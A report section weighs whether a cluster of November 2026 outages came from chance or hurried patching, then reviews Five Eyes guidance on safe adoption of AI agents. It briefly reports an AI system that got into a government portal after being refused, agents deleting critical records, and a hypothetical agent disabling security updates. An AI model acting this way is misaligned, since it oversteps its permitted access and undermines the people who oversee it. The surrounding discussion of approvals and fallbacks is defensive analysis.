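The idea is reasonable, but published reports explicitly connect only one of the nine outages, the NSA's, with patching. Apple's internal update may or may not have been a security patch. One of Microsoft's bugs appeared the day before the outage, which could fit a hurried change, but the other had gone undetected for three months. Work on new equipment preceded the air traffic failure, and Workday was apparently testing its backup. Clayton's statement deserves some weight because he may have had information that the companies did not publish, but outsiders cannot check it.

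The main evidence that the outages coincided by chance comes from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services. Mark Giles, who directs research at its parent company, said in *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026) that nothing really linked the outages. Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have become less common since about 2022. Downdetector records a large outage, meaning more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, slightly more than once a week on average, but it recorded four in the week that ended on November 17.

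A simple calculation supports Giles. If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.1 a week, the probability of four or more in a given week would be 2.6%, and the probability of at least one such week in a year would be about 74%. People asked for an explanation of this week because it had been a bad one, so it was not chosen at random.

But large outages are probably not fully independent. If they were, a week with five or more would occur only about once in three and a half years, yet the previous year had two such weeks, one at Christmas and one in June. Heavy use of many services at Christmas might explain the first, so a cluster can have a shared cause unrelated to patches.

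The hurried patches could also have raised the rate without making every week look unusual. Suppose security patches normally cause a fifth of large outages (an invented figure), and now cause four times as many because companies install twice as many patches and each is twice as likely to fail. The average would rise to 1.76 large outages a week, and the probability of four or more in a week would rise from 2.6% to about 10%. Four in a week would therefore be modest evidence for this explanation. But if the higher rate had lasted for a month, it would have produced about 7.5 outages instead of 4.7. According to Gioino, the number over 30 days was typical, because October had been quiet.

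Downdetector received 6.4 million American reports that week, four times the usual number, but nearly 3.9 million of them concerned Microsoft. The remaining 2.5 million are about 1.6 times the total for a typical week. Downdetector also flagged 67 American services on November 17, compared with 16 on a typical day, which is stronger evidence of a connection than the number of reports. Some of these outages may have been one failure counted several times, since Apple's update disrupted iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store together.

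The failures of November 2026 were much less alike than those of June 1991, which a telephone company wrongly dismissed as coincidence. On the published evidence, coincidence is probably the better explanation for most of the 2026 failures, while hurried patching explains the NSA's and perhaps a few others. The organisations could test this by disclosing whether a security patch caused each failure and whether they had shortened their usual testing.

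Even if the patching explanation is right, AI only found the flaws. No published account shows that AI agents installed the patches that failed. If companies later let agents install patches, they could close known flaws faster, but a defective patch could reach many more systems before anyone noticed. A staged rollout limits that risk but leaves some systems open to attack for longer.

### The Five Eyes guidance

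On May 1, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is not binding.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting with limited authority and extending it gradually as the organisation learns how the agents behave. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using agents for most repairs to the core of a telephone network or to a power grid. It also conflicts with the telecom industry's aim of reaching levels 4 and 5.

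A person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The agencies' examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records, so the rule would cover the deletions at AWS and in Cursor. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges a repair may also misjudge its risk. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request was refused, which suggests that the limits must be technical ones that an agent cannot bypass.

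Approval also takes time. If an agent can correct a fault in one minute but waits ten for a controller, it loses most of its speed advantage. A company could avoid some of this delay by approving certain repairs in advance, such as restarting one router when a spare is working. It would still need to limit how many of these repairs agents could make at once, because a restart that is safe at one site can be disastrous if it happens at 90 sites together.

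The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and they want a person to approve high-risk actions as well. They also recommend redundant agents that check each other's outputs, but they do not ask for these agents to use different models. Agents often make the same mistakes, so several approvals from the same model may add little protection.

The guidance covers several kinds of fallback:

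- agents that stop and ask a person when they are uncertain
- a way to return to an earlier version of an agent that behaved well
- partial service when some of an agent's functions fail
- separation between agents, so that a failure in one does not spread
- tested procedures for detecting and containing an agent that an attacker has taken over.

Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but identical agents may all stop at the same time. Suppose 100 agents encounter the same unfamiliar fault and each asks for help. Five controllers who each take 20 minutes per request would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to handle them all. Similarly, in the 2023 Optus outage, about 90 routers disconnected at the same time because of their safety settings.

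The agencies recognise that agents can make a failure worse. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, agents repeatedly change their plans and pass tasks to each other until they use up the system's resources, much as retries can keep a service overloaded. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates because they require a restart.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on human approval in July. In August, after an incident involving an agent, it again advised people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions.

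The guidance includes no recommendation to keep enough staff to run a service without agents, or to have those staff practise. For industrial equipment, it refers readers to separate advice from CISA. An earlier version of an agent is a good fallback if an update caused the fault, but the company still needs people who can do the work when the supplier's service is down or both versions misdiagnose the fault.
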